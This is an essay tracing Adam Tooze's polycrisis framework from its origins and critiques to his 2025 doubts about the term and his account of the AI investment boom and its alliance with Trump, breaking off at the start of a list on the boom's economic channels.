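# Adam Tooze's polycrisis framework and the place of AI and technology in it

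## What does Tooze mean by polycrisis, and where did technology fit in 2022?

A polycrisis is a situation in which several different shocks interact, so that the whole is harder to cope with than the sum of the parts. The word dates from the 1990s but became widely known only in 2022, when the economic historian Adam Tooze used it in the Financial Times. Tooze, who teaches at Columbia University, became known for *Crashed* (2018), a history of the 2008 financial crisis and its aftermath, and then wrote *Shutdown* (2021), on the economic shock of Covid. He also writes Chartbook, a daily newsletter with more than 160,000 subscribers according to *The crisis whisperer* (Baird, 2026).

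### From Morin to the Financial Times

The word "polycrisis" comes from the French thinker Edgar Morin and Anne-Brigitte Kern. Patel (2026), in *Where the danger lies*, traces it to a subheading in their 1993 book *Terre-Patrie*. Other accounts, including Morin's own in *The Polycrisis Demands a Renewed Humanism* (2025), date it to 1999, the year of the English translation, *Homeland Earth*. Morin and Kern meant crises that no longer came one at a time and made each other worse in feedback loops.

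Jean-Claude Juncker brought the word into politics as president of the European Commission. Two days before Britain voted to leave the European Union, he spoke to a Greek business federation (*Speech by President Jean-Claude Juncker at the Annual General Meeting*, 2016). He listed security threats, the refugee crisis and the British referendum, and said these had "not only arrived at the same time" but also fed each other. He treated the polycrisis as temporary. In *What Is a Global Polycrisis?*, Janzwood and Homer-Dixon (2022) quote a 2018 speech in which he announced that the EU had turned the page on it.

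Tooze came across the word in 2017, while finishing *Crashed*. He explains in the Chartbook essay *Polycrisis* that he liked the prefix because "poly" pointed to many different challenges without naming one of them as the source of the rest. In *Shutdown* he used the word for a European view of the crisis, which he contrasted with the American habit of seeing a single great national crisis centred on Donald Trump, and with the analysis of Chen Yixin, a leading thinker in Xi Jinping's security apparatus. He first defined the term, briefly, in the Chartbook essay *Defining polycrisis* in June 2022. His FT column *Welcome to the world of the polycrisis* (2022) followed on 28 October, published alongside *Polycrisis*. Three months later, people were using the word throughout the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos.

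Tooze did not coin the word "polycrisis", although he opened another Chartbook essay, *Polycrisis revisited*, in September 2025 by saying that he had "coined the phrase" in 2022. In his 2022 column he credited Morin with the word and Juncker with popularizing it, and when the World Economic Forum interviewed him at Davos in January 2023, he began by clarifying that "it's not my idea". Later in the 2025 essay he calls polycrisis a "found concept" that he picked up from Juncker. By "coined" he probably meant that he had made the word famous.

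### The argument of the column

Tooze originally drafted the column to run to only 750 words, so he sets out the idea briefly. A problem becomes a crisis, he writes, when it "challenges our ability to cope and thus threatens our identity". Whether something is a crisis therefore depends partly on who faces it, since a flood that one state absorbs may overwhelm another. In a polycrisis, different kinds of shocks interact, and the result is more overwhelming than the sum of the parts. Tooze gives as much space to how this feels as to how it works. He asks whether the Mississippi is really running dry, whether rioters really threatened the US Capitol, and whether the West is really about to uncouple its economies from China's. He answers that things that once seemed fanciful are now facts.

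Tooze argues that in the 1970s a communist, an ecologist and an anxious conservative could each have blamed a single cause, whether late capitalism, too much or too little growth, or an excess of entitlement. That let them imagine a single cure, either social revolution or neoliberalism (leaving as much as possible to markets). He finds neither cure plausible after the crises of the fifteen years before 2022.

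Tooze insists that the polycrisis is driven by a finite number of forces but more than one, and he lists economics, politics, geopolitics and the natural environment. In the Chartbook essay he considers the objection that there is a single cause, namely economic development or capitalism. Following the French sociologist Bruno Latour, he replies that nobody understands growth well enough for it to serve as the single explanation, and that Marxists would first have to explain how China under Communist rule became the main driver of environmental change. At Davos he told the World Economic Forum that Nigeria is thoroughly capitalist but hardly counts in global carbon emissions, while China, a "weird state capitalist place", accounts for 28% of them. Something besides capitalism must therefore be at work, such as urbanisation or a particular model of forced industrialisation.

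The comparison shows that the label "capitalist" predicts little by itself. It is a weaker argument against someone who uses "capitalism" to mean the whole history of who industrialised, when, and for whose market. Critics on the left have since complained that the word "polycrisis" hides that history.

Tooze rests much of his case that the polycrisis is new on scale, because he admits that 2008 and 2009 also brought several crises at once. Russia invaded Georgia, banks failed, talks on world trade and the climate broke down, and swine flu spread. In the early 1970s, the world had less than half its present population, and China and India were desperately poor. By 2022, according to Tooze's figures, the world economy produced $90 trillion a year, states held 12,705 nuclear weapons, and humanity emitted 35 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide annually. He thinks anyone who expects the problems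 of fifty years ago overlooks how fast the world has changed.

The column ends gloomily. Modern history looks to Tooze like improvisation, and he does not believe in what he calls the "Wagnerian scenario", in which one dominant tension might come to a head and resolve itself. Governments have avoided several great depressions and nuclear war, and scientists have developed vaccines, but such successes seldom change the underlying trends, and so "the more successful we are at coping, the more the tension builds". In Chartbook he connects this with Ulrich Beck, the German sociologist of "risk society", who taught that modern risks are no longer simply natural. Christopher Hobson, a scholar of international relations, responded to the column in his newsletter, Imperfect Notes, with a similar idea from the sociologist Wolfgang Streeck, who argues that governments postpone crises instead of resolving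 them, and that each time the problems grow while the means to deal with them shrink.

This is the boldest claim in the column, and Tooze hardly argues for it. His best evidence is a few lines about the British bond market near the start.

### The British bond panic

On 23 September 2022 the new British prime minister, Liz Truss, and her chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced tax cuts of £45 billion, according to Tooze's *Liz Truss's Britain Is a Morbid Symptom of the World's New Era* (2022). Investors sold British government bonds, known as gilts. When a bond's price falls, its yield rises, and the state has to pay more to borrow. Apricitas' *Gilt Trip* shows the yield on 30-year gilts rising from 3.7% on the day of the announcement to 5% four days later. Truss left office within weeks of the announcement.

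Tooze grants that one might call this "a textbook case of market discipline", in which a government blundered and investors punished it. But he is more interested in why gilts were so volatile in the first place. The state had committed to enormous energy subsidies after the war in Ukraine drove up prices that were already high. Meanwhile, the Bank of England wanted to unwind the huge portfolio of gilts it had bought to fight the pandemic slump. Tooze doesn't spell out the combined effect, but the subsidies meant the Treasury would have to borrow more, the Bank's plan meant private investors would have to hold gilts the Bank no longer wanted, and the tax cuts added to the amount those investors would have to buy. The pandemic, the war and the reckless budget had separate origins, but all three affected the price of gilts.

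The fall became a panic partly because of how British pension funds invested, which Tooze leaves out of the column. Many funds used derivatives and borrowed money to match their assets to the pensions they would owe, a strategy known as liability-driven investment. According to ICAEW's *How a blow-up in the gilt market sent shudders through the system*, it had grown from £400 billion in 2011 to £1.6 trillion a decade later. As gilts fell, lenders demanded more collateral. The funds sold gilts to raise it, which pushed prices down further and led lenders to demand still more. The Bank of England stopped the spiral by buying gilts, although it had been planning to sell them. Wolf Street's *Bank of England Explains Why Intervention Wasn't Pivot to QE* (2022) quotes the Bank's deputy governor, Jon Cunliffe, who said the Bank had considered the danger but the repricing "far exceeded historical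 moves". If yields had risen more slowly, he said, the funds could have sold in an orderly way.

A sceptic could explain the whole episode in purely financial terms, through a careless budget and a fragile pension sector, without mentioning the virus or the war. Cunliffe's remark supports Tooze's argument a little, since the size and speed of the move broke the funds, and the strains Tooze describes are a plausible reason why investors reacted so violently. But neither Tooze nor the financial accounts separate out what each strain would have done alone. The case is therefore better as an illustration of how the strains were entangled than as proof that their combined effect exceeded the sum of their separate effects. It gives stronger support to the point about coping, because the Bank bought bonds to get the economy through the pandemic, and its resulting holdings helped to make 2022 dangerous.

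### Looser and stricter definitions

Tooze came closest to a method in *Defining polycrisis*, four months before the column. He counted seven large risks for the next six to eighteen months, including nuclear escalation, a new Covid variant, stagflation, hunger and a eurozone debt crisis, and drew up a table of how each would affect the others. Some of the effects were calming. New lockdowns in China, for instance, would probably lower commodity prices and so ease inflation. Nuclear escalation would make several other risks far worse, though none of the others would make it much more likely. All the other major risks would aggravate hunger, but hunger would have little effect on them because it would mostly strike poor and powerless people. "Some people receive shocks. Others dish them out," he concluded. On balance the interactions tended to escalate, and he offered that as the definition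 of a polycrisis. He called the table provisional and highly debatable, and left some cells blank or marked them with a question mark.

Janzwood and Homer-Dixon, writing independently at the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, proposed a stricter definition. They start from systemic risk, a threat that arises in one system and spreads to endanger others, as when a drought leads to food shortages and then to riots. They define a polycrisis as three or more such risks that interact and produce a single, larger crisis. They argue that analysts can deal with two risks without a new word, but that the possible combinations multiply rapidly from three upwards. (Two risks can affect each other in two ways, three in six, and Tooze's seven in 42.) They add that the risks in a polycrisis synchronise and so reach breaking point together or in quick succession, but they offer little evidence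 for this beyond an analogy from physics, in which metronomes on a light shared platform fall into step. They call a polycrisis *global* only if it could also do irreversible and catastrophic harm to humanity's prospects.

By that standard, the British bond panic, which the Bank of England calmed within weeks, falls far short of a global polycrisis and might barely qualify as a local one. Tooze blurs the difference in Chartbook, where he quotes the definition of a global polycrisis as if it covered every polycrisis. Janzwood and Homer-Dixon also advise against using "the global polycrisis" to mean all the systemic risks facing humanity combined, because the term then loses its analytical value. Tooze's use of "the polycrisis" is close to the usage they advise against. He does not seem to mind, since at Davos he described the term as "kind of arm-waving", a way of pointing out that a lot is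 happening at once.

He also reprinted a list of eight properties of a polycrisis from Davies and Hobson's *An embarrassment of changes*, an article on Covid and the study of international relations. Half of the list covers the familiar ideas that crises coincide, feed back into each other, amplify each other and add up to more than their sum. Davies and Hobson also use "cross purposes" to mean that work on one crisis can obstruct work on another, as the Bank of England found when it wanted to sell gilts but had to buy them. "Layering", a term Tooze had taken from Chen Yixin, means that present disputes pile up on historical ones, and ideological quarrels on material interests. "The breakdown of shared meaning" means that people understand the same crises so differently that they can no longer agree where one ends and the next begins.

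Hobson returned to the list in 2025, in Imperfect Notes' *Polycrisis redux deluxe*. He complained that most people stop at coincidence, feedback and the sum of the parts, whereas he now sees the loss of shared meaning as increasingly central. That is close to Tooze's starting point, where a crisis threatens people's identity, but the Cascade definition includes nothing similar.

### Technology as a remedy

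Technology has a small part in these texts, mostly as a remedy for crises. In the column, Tooze counts vaccines among the successes of modern crisis management and allows that innovation may "perhaps" master the environmental crises ahead. But he says technological fixes, like crisis-fighting, rarely address the underlying trends. Vaccines are a fair example, since they can control one pandemic without changing the economic development that, in his account, produces new animal-borne diseases.

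Tooze was more favourable to technical fixes at Davos. He drew on John Maynard Keynes, who hoped that economists could deal with problems such as unemployment by technical means, so that fragile democracies could concentrate on questions that need real political agreement. Tooze calls this "black boxing". A vaccine is a black box because it works by itself once politicians have persuaded people to take it, whereas social distancing demanded more discipline and organisation than most societies could manage. Cheap solar panels are another, though he wants buyers to face the question of slave labour in their manufacture. He told the World Economic Forum that he was not recommending "a naive techno-optimism", which he regards as a denial of politics. He also doubted that the optimists were serious, since by his account governments worldwide spend less on energy research than American families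 spend on food and treats for their cats and dogs.

Solar power does not fit the column well, because cheap clean electricity does act on an underlying trend. But Tooze had written that fixes do so "all too rarely", which allows for exceptions. The two texts are consistent if the main use of a fix is to free political capacity for something harder. In both, a fix does not replace politics. Tooze called the nuclear reactor incredibly dangerous and incredibly powerful, and said that everything depends on who runs it and on the politics of running it.

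Technology is also in the background of what Tooze says about China. He lists the uncoupling of Western economies from China among the things that once seemed fanciful but had become fact, and he expects a new cold war that is "only just getting going". The US government had restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China three weeks before the column appeared, but Tooze does not mention chips. He treats the break with China as geopolitical in the column, and in the Chartbook essay he blames the tension on leaders in Russia, China and the United States who act as though their countries' identities were at stake.

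Tooze does not mention artificial intelligence in the column or the accompanying Chartbook essay, and it is not among the seven risks of June 2022. In the Davos recording it comes up only after he has finished, when the host recommends another podcast, *In AI We Trust*. Timing partly explains this, since OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the column. But Janzwood and Homer-Dixon, in the paper that Tooze quotes, report that a network of charitable funders had already counted "automation and AI" among the stressors that make up the polycrisis. Their own definition also allows for risks that begin in a technological system. Technology is not one of Tooze's four forces, so a new technology could enter his framework only as a fix or through economics, politics, geopolitics or nature. He wrote about AI at length only in 2025 and 2026, by which time he had begun to doubt the word polycrisis.

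## Is polycrisis an explanation, and why did Tooze come to doubt the word?

Critics began attacking the word "polycrisis" as soon as it became fashionable at Davos. Some thought it added nothing to ordinary history, some that it excused capitalism, and others that it mostly expressed the distress of the people who used it. Tooze answered all of these criticisms, conceding more each time.

### "Just history"

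The historian Niall Ferguson, who sat on a Davos panel about deglobalisation with Tooze in January 2023, thought all this was "just history". The political scientist Daniel Drezner took up the point in Vox. In *Have you heard about "the polycrisis," yet?*, published in Unpopular Front, John Ganz admitted that he at first thought the word was a fancy way to say "lotta stuff going on!"

Tooze replied in *On deglobalisation and polycrisis* (2023) that nobody can call a run of shocks normal or abnormal without a theory of what to expect. From the 1990s onwards, believers in globalisation expected growth, convergence and an end to the violence of earlier history. Anyone who now treats a pandemic, a war and a trade conflict as normal has admitted that those expectations failed, and cannot also claim that globalisation is continuing as usual.

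This is a good reply to the optimists of the 1990s but a weak one to anyone who never shared their optimism. It shows only that expectations have changed. To show that the world has changed, Tooze relies on scale, as he did in 2022. In *Polycrisis & the critique of capitalocentrism*, a Chartbook essay from early 2025, he points to a graph of carbon dioxide emissions and remarks that most classical social theory predates their great rise after 1945.

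In *Global polycrisis*, Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024) make a more careful case for novelty and grant Ferguson part of his point. They count two earlier polycrises in the past half-century, the oil shocks of the 1970s and the financial crisis of 2008–09. They see novelty in how closely the world is connected and how far people have pushed the climate and ecosystems out of balance. World merchandise trade grew twelvefold between 1980 and 2022 (at current prices, so some of that is inflation), and air freight grew sixfold between 1980 and 2020. They argue that systems that are both tightly connected and built from similar parts can fail suddenly, much as one disease can destroy neighbouring fields of the same crop.

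Drezner and the economics writer Noah Smith think shocks usually set off corrections, as when high prices encourage new supply. Tooze finds this complacent and prefers Keynes's picture, in which an economy can get stuck with mass unemployment until somebody intervenes. But Tooze's June 2022 table of risks included several calming effects, so the two sides disagree about how often corrections outweigh the shocks, which neither has counted.

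### One cause or many

*The mirage of polycrisis* (Cant, 2025) makes a different, Marxist criticism. Tooze had written that a problem becomes a crisis when it threatens "our" identity. Cant asks who "we" are and answers that it is the state. He compares the polycrisis to a spider's web, with the state in the middle and a separate crisis at the end of each thread. A reader who adopts the state's position looks for which crises are active and has little reason to ask whether they share a cause. Cant argues that this view leaves out class conflict and makes stabilising capitalism the only politics available. He builds on the Marxist historian Perry Anderson, who complained in 2019 that Tooze describes in great detail how people coped with events but avoids explaining the structures behind them.

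Palley (2026) puts the same objection in *Capitalism and the polycrisis* as a choice between "bad apples" and a "bad barrel". He lists six crises: economic instability, inequality, AI and robotics, the drift to "proto-fascism", American militarism and ecological catastrophe. On the liberal view, which he attributes to Tooze, these are separate bad apples, though one may make another worse. On the Marxist view, capitalism is the barrel that spoils them all. Palley counts technology as a crisis in its own right, which Tooze did not do in 2022.

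Tooze usually replies by asking how a single cause can explain Communist-led China's part in environmental change. In the 2022 Chartbook essay he added that sophisticated Marxists had given up single-cause theories by the 1960s, and that a Marxism able to explain China would itself be a theory of polycrisis. He returned to the point in *On thinking in medias res*, an interview from the summer of 2024, saying that ExxonMobil ranks only fifth among the world's corporate polluters and that the companies at the top are mostly state-owned, such as China Coal and Saudi Aramco.

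These facts are a problem for anyone who blames private Western companies. They are less of a problem for Palley, who could answer that a state-owned company selling coal to factories that export to the world is part of the same system. Cant does not discuss China.

Tooze made a fuller case after a debate with the philosopher Nancy Fraser and others at the New School. He borrows the term "capitalocentrism" from J. K. Gibson-Graham, the shared pen name of two feminist geographers, who used it for the habit of putting capitalism at the center of every account of society. Some Marxists think that Marx, Antonio Gramsci and Karl Polanyi already explain the present. Tooze calls that a gamble at long odds, given how much the world has grown since they wrote. Others look to Louis Althusser and Stuart Hall, who held that events are "overdetermined", meaning that they have many causes, none of which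 is the root of the rest. Tooze likes this idea, but he agrees with Gibson-Graham that writers who try to apply it usually return to treating capitalism as the real cause.

Gibson-Graham blame the slide on an assumption that all of society's institutions work toward the same end. They illustrate it with the literary theorist Eve Kosofsky Sedgwick's "Christmas effect", named after the season when church, state, shops and family all seem to promote the same thing. They prefer to imagine institutions "at loose ends with each other", and find this hopeful because a less unified capitalism leaves more room for alternatives. Tooze is gloomier because he thinks such a world also has more ways to go catastrophically wrong, and that people who trace everything to capitalism underestimate the danger.

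He therefore defends polycrisis as a deliberate irritant, a "weak theory" that keeps people from settling for a strong one too soon. But his argument shows only that nobody has proved the single-cause theory, not that the theory is false.

Palley's apples do not quite fit Tooze, who insisted in 2023 that the coincidence of shocks was no accident and that they were "endogenously self-amplifying", or driven from within. But in the 2024 interview he conceded that he was refusing, or "some would say dodging", the job of describing the process that produces all these effects. The Marxscists' criticism is strongest here, because someone who says that crises come from inside a system should give some account of that system. Cant goes too far when he says that the concept offers no account of how crises interact, since Tooze's 2022 table gave one. But he is right about the politics, since Tooze said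 in the same interview that his answer to the polycrisis was "a long run of management".

### The manager's point of view

Ganz reached a similar conclusion without the Marxism. Keynesians, he writes, believe that capitalism produces dangerous crises and that trained officials can manage them. As Ganz reads him, Tooze still holds the first belief but has lost confidence in the second, which makes polycrisis "the Keynesianism of Despair". The hosts of the left-wing podcast Aufhebunga Bunga, now called Bungacast, used the name Neoliberal Order Breakdown Syndrome for the confusion of managers and experts whose picture of the world has stopped working. By Tooze's account, they diagnosed talk of polycrisis as a case of it late in the summer of 2025.

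Tooze replied that he had "always been sympathetic to this reading", and he counted himself among the managers. His one reservation was that managers who talk about polycrisis have noticed the limits of their own outlook, and that noticing them changes the outlook. He had put this in Hegel's terms in 2023, arguing that believers in business as usual and in a new cold war each have a confident story, and that polycrisis is a weak synthesis of the two that keeps the disappointment and confusion in view. Ganz objects that, for Hegel, a concept shows how apparently conflicting things belong to one whole, whereas polycrisis is closer to a Pandora's box of insoluble problems.

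The diagnosis may well be right about who uses the word, but a bewildered central banker can still be correct that a war and a pandemic are making each other's effects worse. However, Tooze often defends the word by pointing to the bewilderment. In 2023 he gave it three uses: to record how varied the shocks are, to assert that they amplify one another, and to mark the moment when confidence about the future or recent history began to look facile. Only the claim about amplification could explain anything, and he offered no mechanism for it there.

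### Mechanisms

Lawrence and colleagues set out to supply one. They call polycrisis "a buzzword with little substantive content" and define a global polycrisis as the causal entanglement of crises in several global systems, in ways that significantly worsen humanity's prospects. This definition is looser than the one that two of them, Janzwood and Homer-Dixon, proposed in 2022, because the harm no longer has to be irreversible or catastrophic. It also covers harm that is already happening, whereas the older definition covered risks. Lawrence and colleagues conclude that the world is in a polycrisis now.

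Their account starts with a single system, which they picture as a ball resting in a basin. Slow *stresses*, such as rising debt or a warming climate, make the basin shallower. A fast *trigger*, such as a bankruptcy or an invasion, then knocks the ball out, and the crisis lasts until the ball settles again. Before 2008 the stresses included a growing trade in opaque securities based on overpriced housing, and banks' growing dependence on each other. The collapse of Lehman Brothers was the trigger. Central banks ended the crisis, and the world economy settled into a new state of low growth and very low interest rates.

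Crises in different systems can then become linked in three ways:

- **Common stresses** weaken several systems at once. An ageing population puts pressure on hospitals and also shrinks the workforce.
- **Domino effects** run from one system to the next. The pandemic led governments to spend heavily, which fed inflation.
- **Feedback loops** run both ways. Economic turmoil helps nationalist leaders into power, and when they cut ties with the world economy they make the turmoil worse, then blame it on foreigners.

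The distinction matters in practice because a barrier between two systems might stop a domino effect but would do nothing about a stress they share. It also makes the choice between apples and barrel less stark, because capitalism could be a common stress. Lawrence and colleagues blame neoliberal policies for making the world economy too uniform and too tightly connected.

They have not yet explained the present crisis, though. They write that its parts are certainly connected, "although exactly how remains unclear", and their diagrams show the possible direction of effects but not their strength. Such work draws on the theory of complex systems, which the political scientist Henry Farrell, in Programmable Mutter's *When the polycrisis hits the omnishambles, what comes next?*, considers much better at describing complicated interactions than at predicting their outcome. Still, researchers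 can test whether a particular stress made a particular crisis more likely, and nothing in Tooze's version is as easy to test.

Hobson, who has used the word "polycrisis" for as long as Tooze has been promoting it, compares the Cascade Institute's approach with Tooze's in Imperfect Notes' *In media res, in the style of immediacy*. He values the institute's clarity, but wonders whether its researchers share climate scientists' mistaken hope that proving the danger would make people act. He also has doubts about Tooze's habit of thinking in the middle of events. In December 2024, when Tooze had major surgery, he and his team published 39 Substack posts and three podcast episodes.

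Tooze told an interviewer in 2024 that "if you think you have 'figured it out', you are not experiencing polycrisis". Taken literally, this means that successfully explaining a polycrisis would end it. Tooze therefore uses the word to describe a predicament, including the confusion of the people in it. Lawrence and colleagues have begun to turn the concept into an explanation, but only by treating that confusion as a gap in knowledge that research could close.

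### From forces to people

Tooze's own doubts had a different source. In November 2024, shortly after Donald Trump's re-election, he gave the Maeder Lecture at the New School. The New School's *Polycrisis and the Fraying of U.S. Hegemony* advertised the lecture as an occasion to take stock of American leadership. In it, Tooze introduced "hyper-agency", his word for powerful actors who seem free of the usual restraints. When he wrote up the argument a few weeks later, he named the violence of hyper-agency as one possible source of catastrophe, alongside environmental shocks and the emptiness of public debate. He gave Elon Musk as his example of runaway oligarchic wealth. He was still defending polycrisis then.

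By September 2025, Tooze had decided that the word "polycrisis" "no longer seems so apt" as a description of the general situation. He explained this in an FT column and the accompanying Chartbook essay, *Polycrisis revisited*. He still applied the word to particular places, and noted that the World Bank uses something like it for countries in conflict.

The first of his two reasons is that events are now driven by people whom anyone can name. "Crisis" comes from Greek medicine, where it meant the turning point of a fever, and it still suggests a blind force that nobody intended. Tooze thinks the word suited 2022 better than 2025. "Netanyahu is not a pandemic," he writes, and he considers it an obscene euphemism to speak of a crisis in Gaza rather than of genocide or ethnic cleansing. He also sees Trump and his movement as different in kind from the "animal spirits" that Keynes saw in investors,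 so what happens around the pool at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida, may matter.

Tooze does not think that naming people fully explains events. "Trump" might mean a man, his money, his connections or what he represents, and explaining what he represents means returning to social forces. Looking at Trump's whole network can be illuminating, but it can also slide into conspiracy theory. Tooze did consider leaders' decisions in 2022, but he later gave them more weight.

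Tooze wrote the column in response to impatient financial commentators, who kept asking when a crisis in the market for US government debt would punish Trump. A sell-off would have raised the government's borrowing costs and perhaps forced him to retreat, as one had forced Liz Truss to in Britain. Tooze admits that this would have been a "huge relief" to many people like him. They could have gone back to discussing deficits and balance sheets, which they understand, knowing that even Trump was subject to gravity. Without that they seemed to be in "outer space", the feeling he had meant to convey by hyper-agency. The wish was odd, because Tooze considers the Treasury market the pivot of the global financial system and thinks its near-collapse in March 2020 was arguably more dangerous than the bank failures of 2008. He took it as a warning that analysts prefer impersonal forces partly because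 they are trained to study them.

But the lack of a crash does not show that anonymous forces had stopped constraining Trump. Tooze cites the FT columnist Gillian Tett, who observed that AI allows chief executives to look past present damage to a future of "hyper-growth". If optimism about AI was keeping business quiet, Trump's freedom of action depended on the market's mood, which is the kind of anonymous force that Tooze had said no longer explained much. Farrell had also shown, early in 2025, how Trump could fit into the polycrisis framework. He argued that good governments damp down crises before they can feed on each other, whereas Trump's was speeding them up and dismantling the means of controlling them. On that account, powerful individuals make a polycrisis worse, and their influence is no reason to give up the word.

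### Whether there is a patient to save

Tooze's other reason for doubting the word concerns its medical sense, in which a crisis happens to someone who was once well and might recover. He asks who would think of the world as such a patient, and finds two groups. Some are theorists, from macroeconomists to Marxists, who believe they understand the whole. Others are "social doctors", the officials and managers who think the world needs managing, among whom he includes Joe Biden's team. Trump disputes their most basic ideas about how the world works, so they cannot treat him as just one more symptom. Tooze ends by recalling that the patient in a crisis may either recover or die.

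This is a better argument against the managers' use of the word than against Tooze's own. In 2022 he had already written of a tightrope walk without end, which does not imply a cure. The argument also doesn't apply to Lawrence and colleagues, who never assume that a system will return to health. In their scheme, a crisis can also end when the system settles into a new state that is stable and terrible, and they give slavery and imperialism as examples of harm that lasted because it was stable. Their framework could therefore describe what might follow if the old order is dead, as Tooze fears.

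Tooze has not treated the revision as a clean break. In *Against historic normalization* (3 October 2026), he presents his latest FT column, on why the AI race is not a new Manhattan Project, as part of "a long-running series that starts with polycrisis" and Neoliberal Order Breakdown Syndrome, the critics' diagnosis. The series continues with hyper-agency, then essays on "Mar-a-Lago Stockholm syndrome", the "malign coincidence" of Trump's movement and AI, Musk's space business and "Alien v. Predator". He now sees a refusal to be consoled by history as their common thread. He says people who compare the present with fascism or the Cold War choose stories whose endings they already know and can live with.

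Tooze drew up this list in hindsight, and it makes his thinking seem to have developed more directly than it did, since the 2022 texts did not discuss AI. But he had already linked AI to polycrisis by the summer of 2024, before he had spoken of hyper-agency. He said then that audiences asked him about AI so often that he had made a "polycrisis" diagram for it.

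## How does Tooze explain the AI boom and its alliance with Trump?

In September 2025, the same month he decided that "polycrisis" no longer suited the general situation, Tooze tried to explain one of the surprises of Trump's second term. The heads of the biggest American technology companies, from an industry with a liberal reputation, were gathering around Trump in Washington and following him to Britain and the Gulf. In the Chartbook essay *Malign coincidence*, Tooze argues that ideology and greed are not enough to explain this. He looks instead to hyperscaling, the very large and rapid build-out of computing capacity for AI.

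Tooze first separates companies that are often lumped together as "tech". Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, loudly supports Trump's MAGA movement. Tooze calls such companies "running dogs". The "big beasts" are the hyperscalers (Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta), with Nvidia supplying the chips. He thinks they had leaned liberal because of West Coast politics, their staff and their most influential customers, not because of anything inherent in technology. They could therefore move towards Trump without sharing his beliefs.

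### Two deadlines

Tooze argues that the hyperscalers believe the next few years will settle who controls an epochal technology. They are racing each other, and perhaps also Chinese rivals such as DeepSeek, so they plan in months and quarters. He takes Mark Zuckerberg's casual remark about misspending "a couple hundred billion dollars" as a sign of the mood. Wasting that much money is a smaller risk to someone who thinks a few months' delay could lose them control of the technology.

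Trump's team also has a deadline, because it wants to entrench its rule before his term ends, with Vice President JD Vance as the successor. It tells businesses and universities to get used to the new order, and each institution that gives in makes that order look more permanent. Tooze concludes that the two sides may share little of substance but agree that "the long-term future will be defined between now and 2028".

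Both therefore ignore the medium term. Weakened government agencies, erratic tariffs and tighter rules on H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners, would do much of their damage over five or ten years. The hyperscalers have the power to resist these policies, but according to Tooze they don't because they expect AI to have transformed the world by then. He enjoys how this reverses the familiar complaint that politicians think only of the next election while "patient capital" takes the long view.

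However, Tooze offers little evidence for what the companies believe. Fear of Trump, or gratitude for tax cuts, would also explain their silence. The companies also have some reason to care about the medium term, since they are borrowing to build data centres that should last for years. Tooze's explanation works best as an account of the companies' priorities. A company that cares about the visa system may still decide that a fight over it is not worth a delay.

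### An alliance of convenience

Tooze calls the overlap a coincidence because he does not think MAGA and hyperscaling need each other "in a deep, organic sense". By his account, the companies grasped the scale of the AI race around 2023. They had complaints about Joe Biden but worried more that nobody could predict the 2024 election, so they hedged by opening up to the right.

After Trump won, each side found the other useful. The companies got a government with few industrial plans of its own, no commitment to breaking up monopolies and a fondness for tax cuts. They had plenty of money and mainly needed Washington to keep out of their way. Tooze considers Trump "up for grabs", someone they could win over with flattery and large numbers. Trump got good economic news after his tariffs and cuts to the federal government had shaken confidence in the spring of 2025.

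The interests of Trump and the AI companies conflict most clearly over electricity. Data centres need huge amounts of it, and Trump has turned against renewable energy. Tooze expected this to raise the companies' costs "at the margin" without stopping them, partly because Trump had also made it possible for them to build in the energy-rich Gulf.

Businesses that had no part in building data centres had less to gain from the alliance, but they too kept quiet. Tooze explains their silence with another observation by Gillian Tett. She noticed that AI let chief executives discuss an uncertain future with their investors without mentioning Trump's name, and that it took up so much of their attention that they had less left for the uglier side of his policies. Tooze argues that the boom therefore protected Trump from their criticism.

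By Tooze's own account, the companies chose the alliance deliberately because of the AI race. The only coincidence was that the race sped up just as Trump was returning to power. In *Silicon Valley Needs Washington After All*, the Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes (2026) sees a deeper dependence than Tooze does. He argues that the industry has found it cannot do without the state, and now uses it when possible and appeases it when necessary. Trump's help in the Gulf fits that description better than it fits the idea that the companies want to be left alone.

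### Accident or plan

In *We didn't choose AI. Capital did*, the socialist writer Grace Blakeley (2026) goes further and says that capital planned the boom. Big technology companies have invested $1 trillion since it began, which she says could have gone into housing, medicines or renewable energy. They could do this because they are large enough to pursue long-term power without worrying about short-term profit. Amazon lost money for years while investors bet that it would become a monopoly. She thinks investors are now making the same bet on AI companies, which she says have "enclosed" human knowledge and are selling it back to the public.

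Blakeley also describes how the companies finance each other. Nvidia and Oracle put money into OpenAI while it makes losses, because their own profits depend on its success. She expects this arrangement to collapse because American AI companies face too many rivals, Chinese models are cheap, and few businesses have seen large gains in productivity. She predicts that after the crash, the biggest companies will buy the remains of the others and use their greater power to influence governments.

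"Planned" is a strong word for this, since Blakeley describes companies that compete so hard that many will fail, which is closer to Tooze's race than to a plan. But she explains how a few companies became able to commit so much of society's money without asking anyone, which Tooze takes for granted. Her account also makes the alliance with Trump less surprising, since monopolies have reason to court any government.

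It does not explain why the companies courted Trump so eagerly or tolerated policies that hurt them. Tooze's deadlines are more useful for explaining that. Both accounts can be right, because he never says that the boom itself was an accident.

### How the boom reaches the rest of the economy

In February 2026, Tooze discussed the economics of the AI boom with Cameron Abadi, his co-host on the podcast Ones and Tooze. Foreign Policy published the conversation as *Is This What an Economic Bubble Looks Like?* Abadi cites a forecast that American AI companies would invest $650 billion that year. Tooze puts this at about 2% of a $30 trillion economy, up from half a percent not long before. That share is comparable to earlier American technology booms, but smaller than the railway booms of the nineteenth century or the Japanese property boom of the 1980s.

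Abadi asked whether such spending amounts to a fiscal stimulus, and Tooze said that was the right way to think of it. In Keynesian economics, private investment adds to demand just as government spending does. The builders of a data centre spend their wages whether or not it ever makes a profit. The historical comparison shows that the boom is not uniquely large, but not whether it is a bubble. That depends on whether the returns justify the price, which they can fail to do in a boom of any size.

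Other estimates differ because they count different things. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, put American spending on data centres and chip factories at 1% of GDP in mid-2025. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates for the Brookings Institution that investment in data centres and related infrastructure will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or 3.6% of GDP a year. Tooze quoted Konrad Putzier and Justin Lahart's Wall Street Journal report of this estimate in *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History*, a September 2026 issue of his "Top Links".

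The boom affects people outside the industry through several channels:

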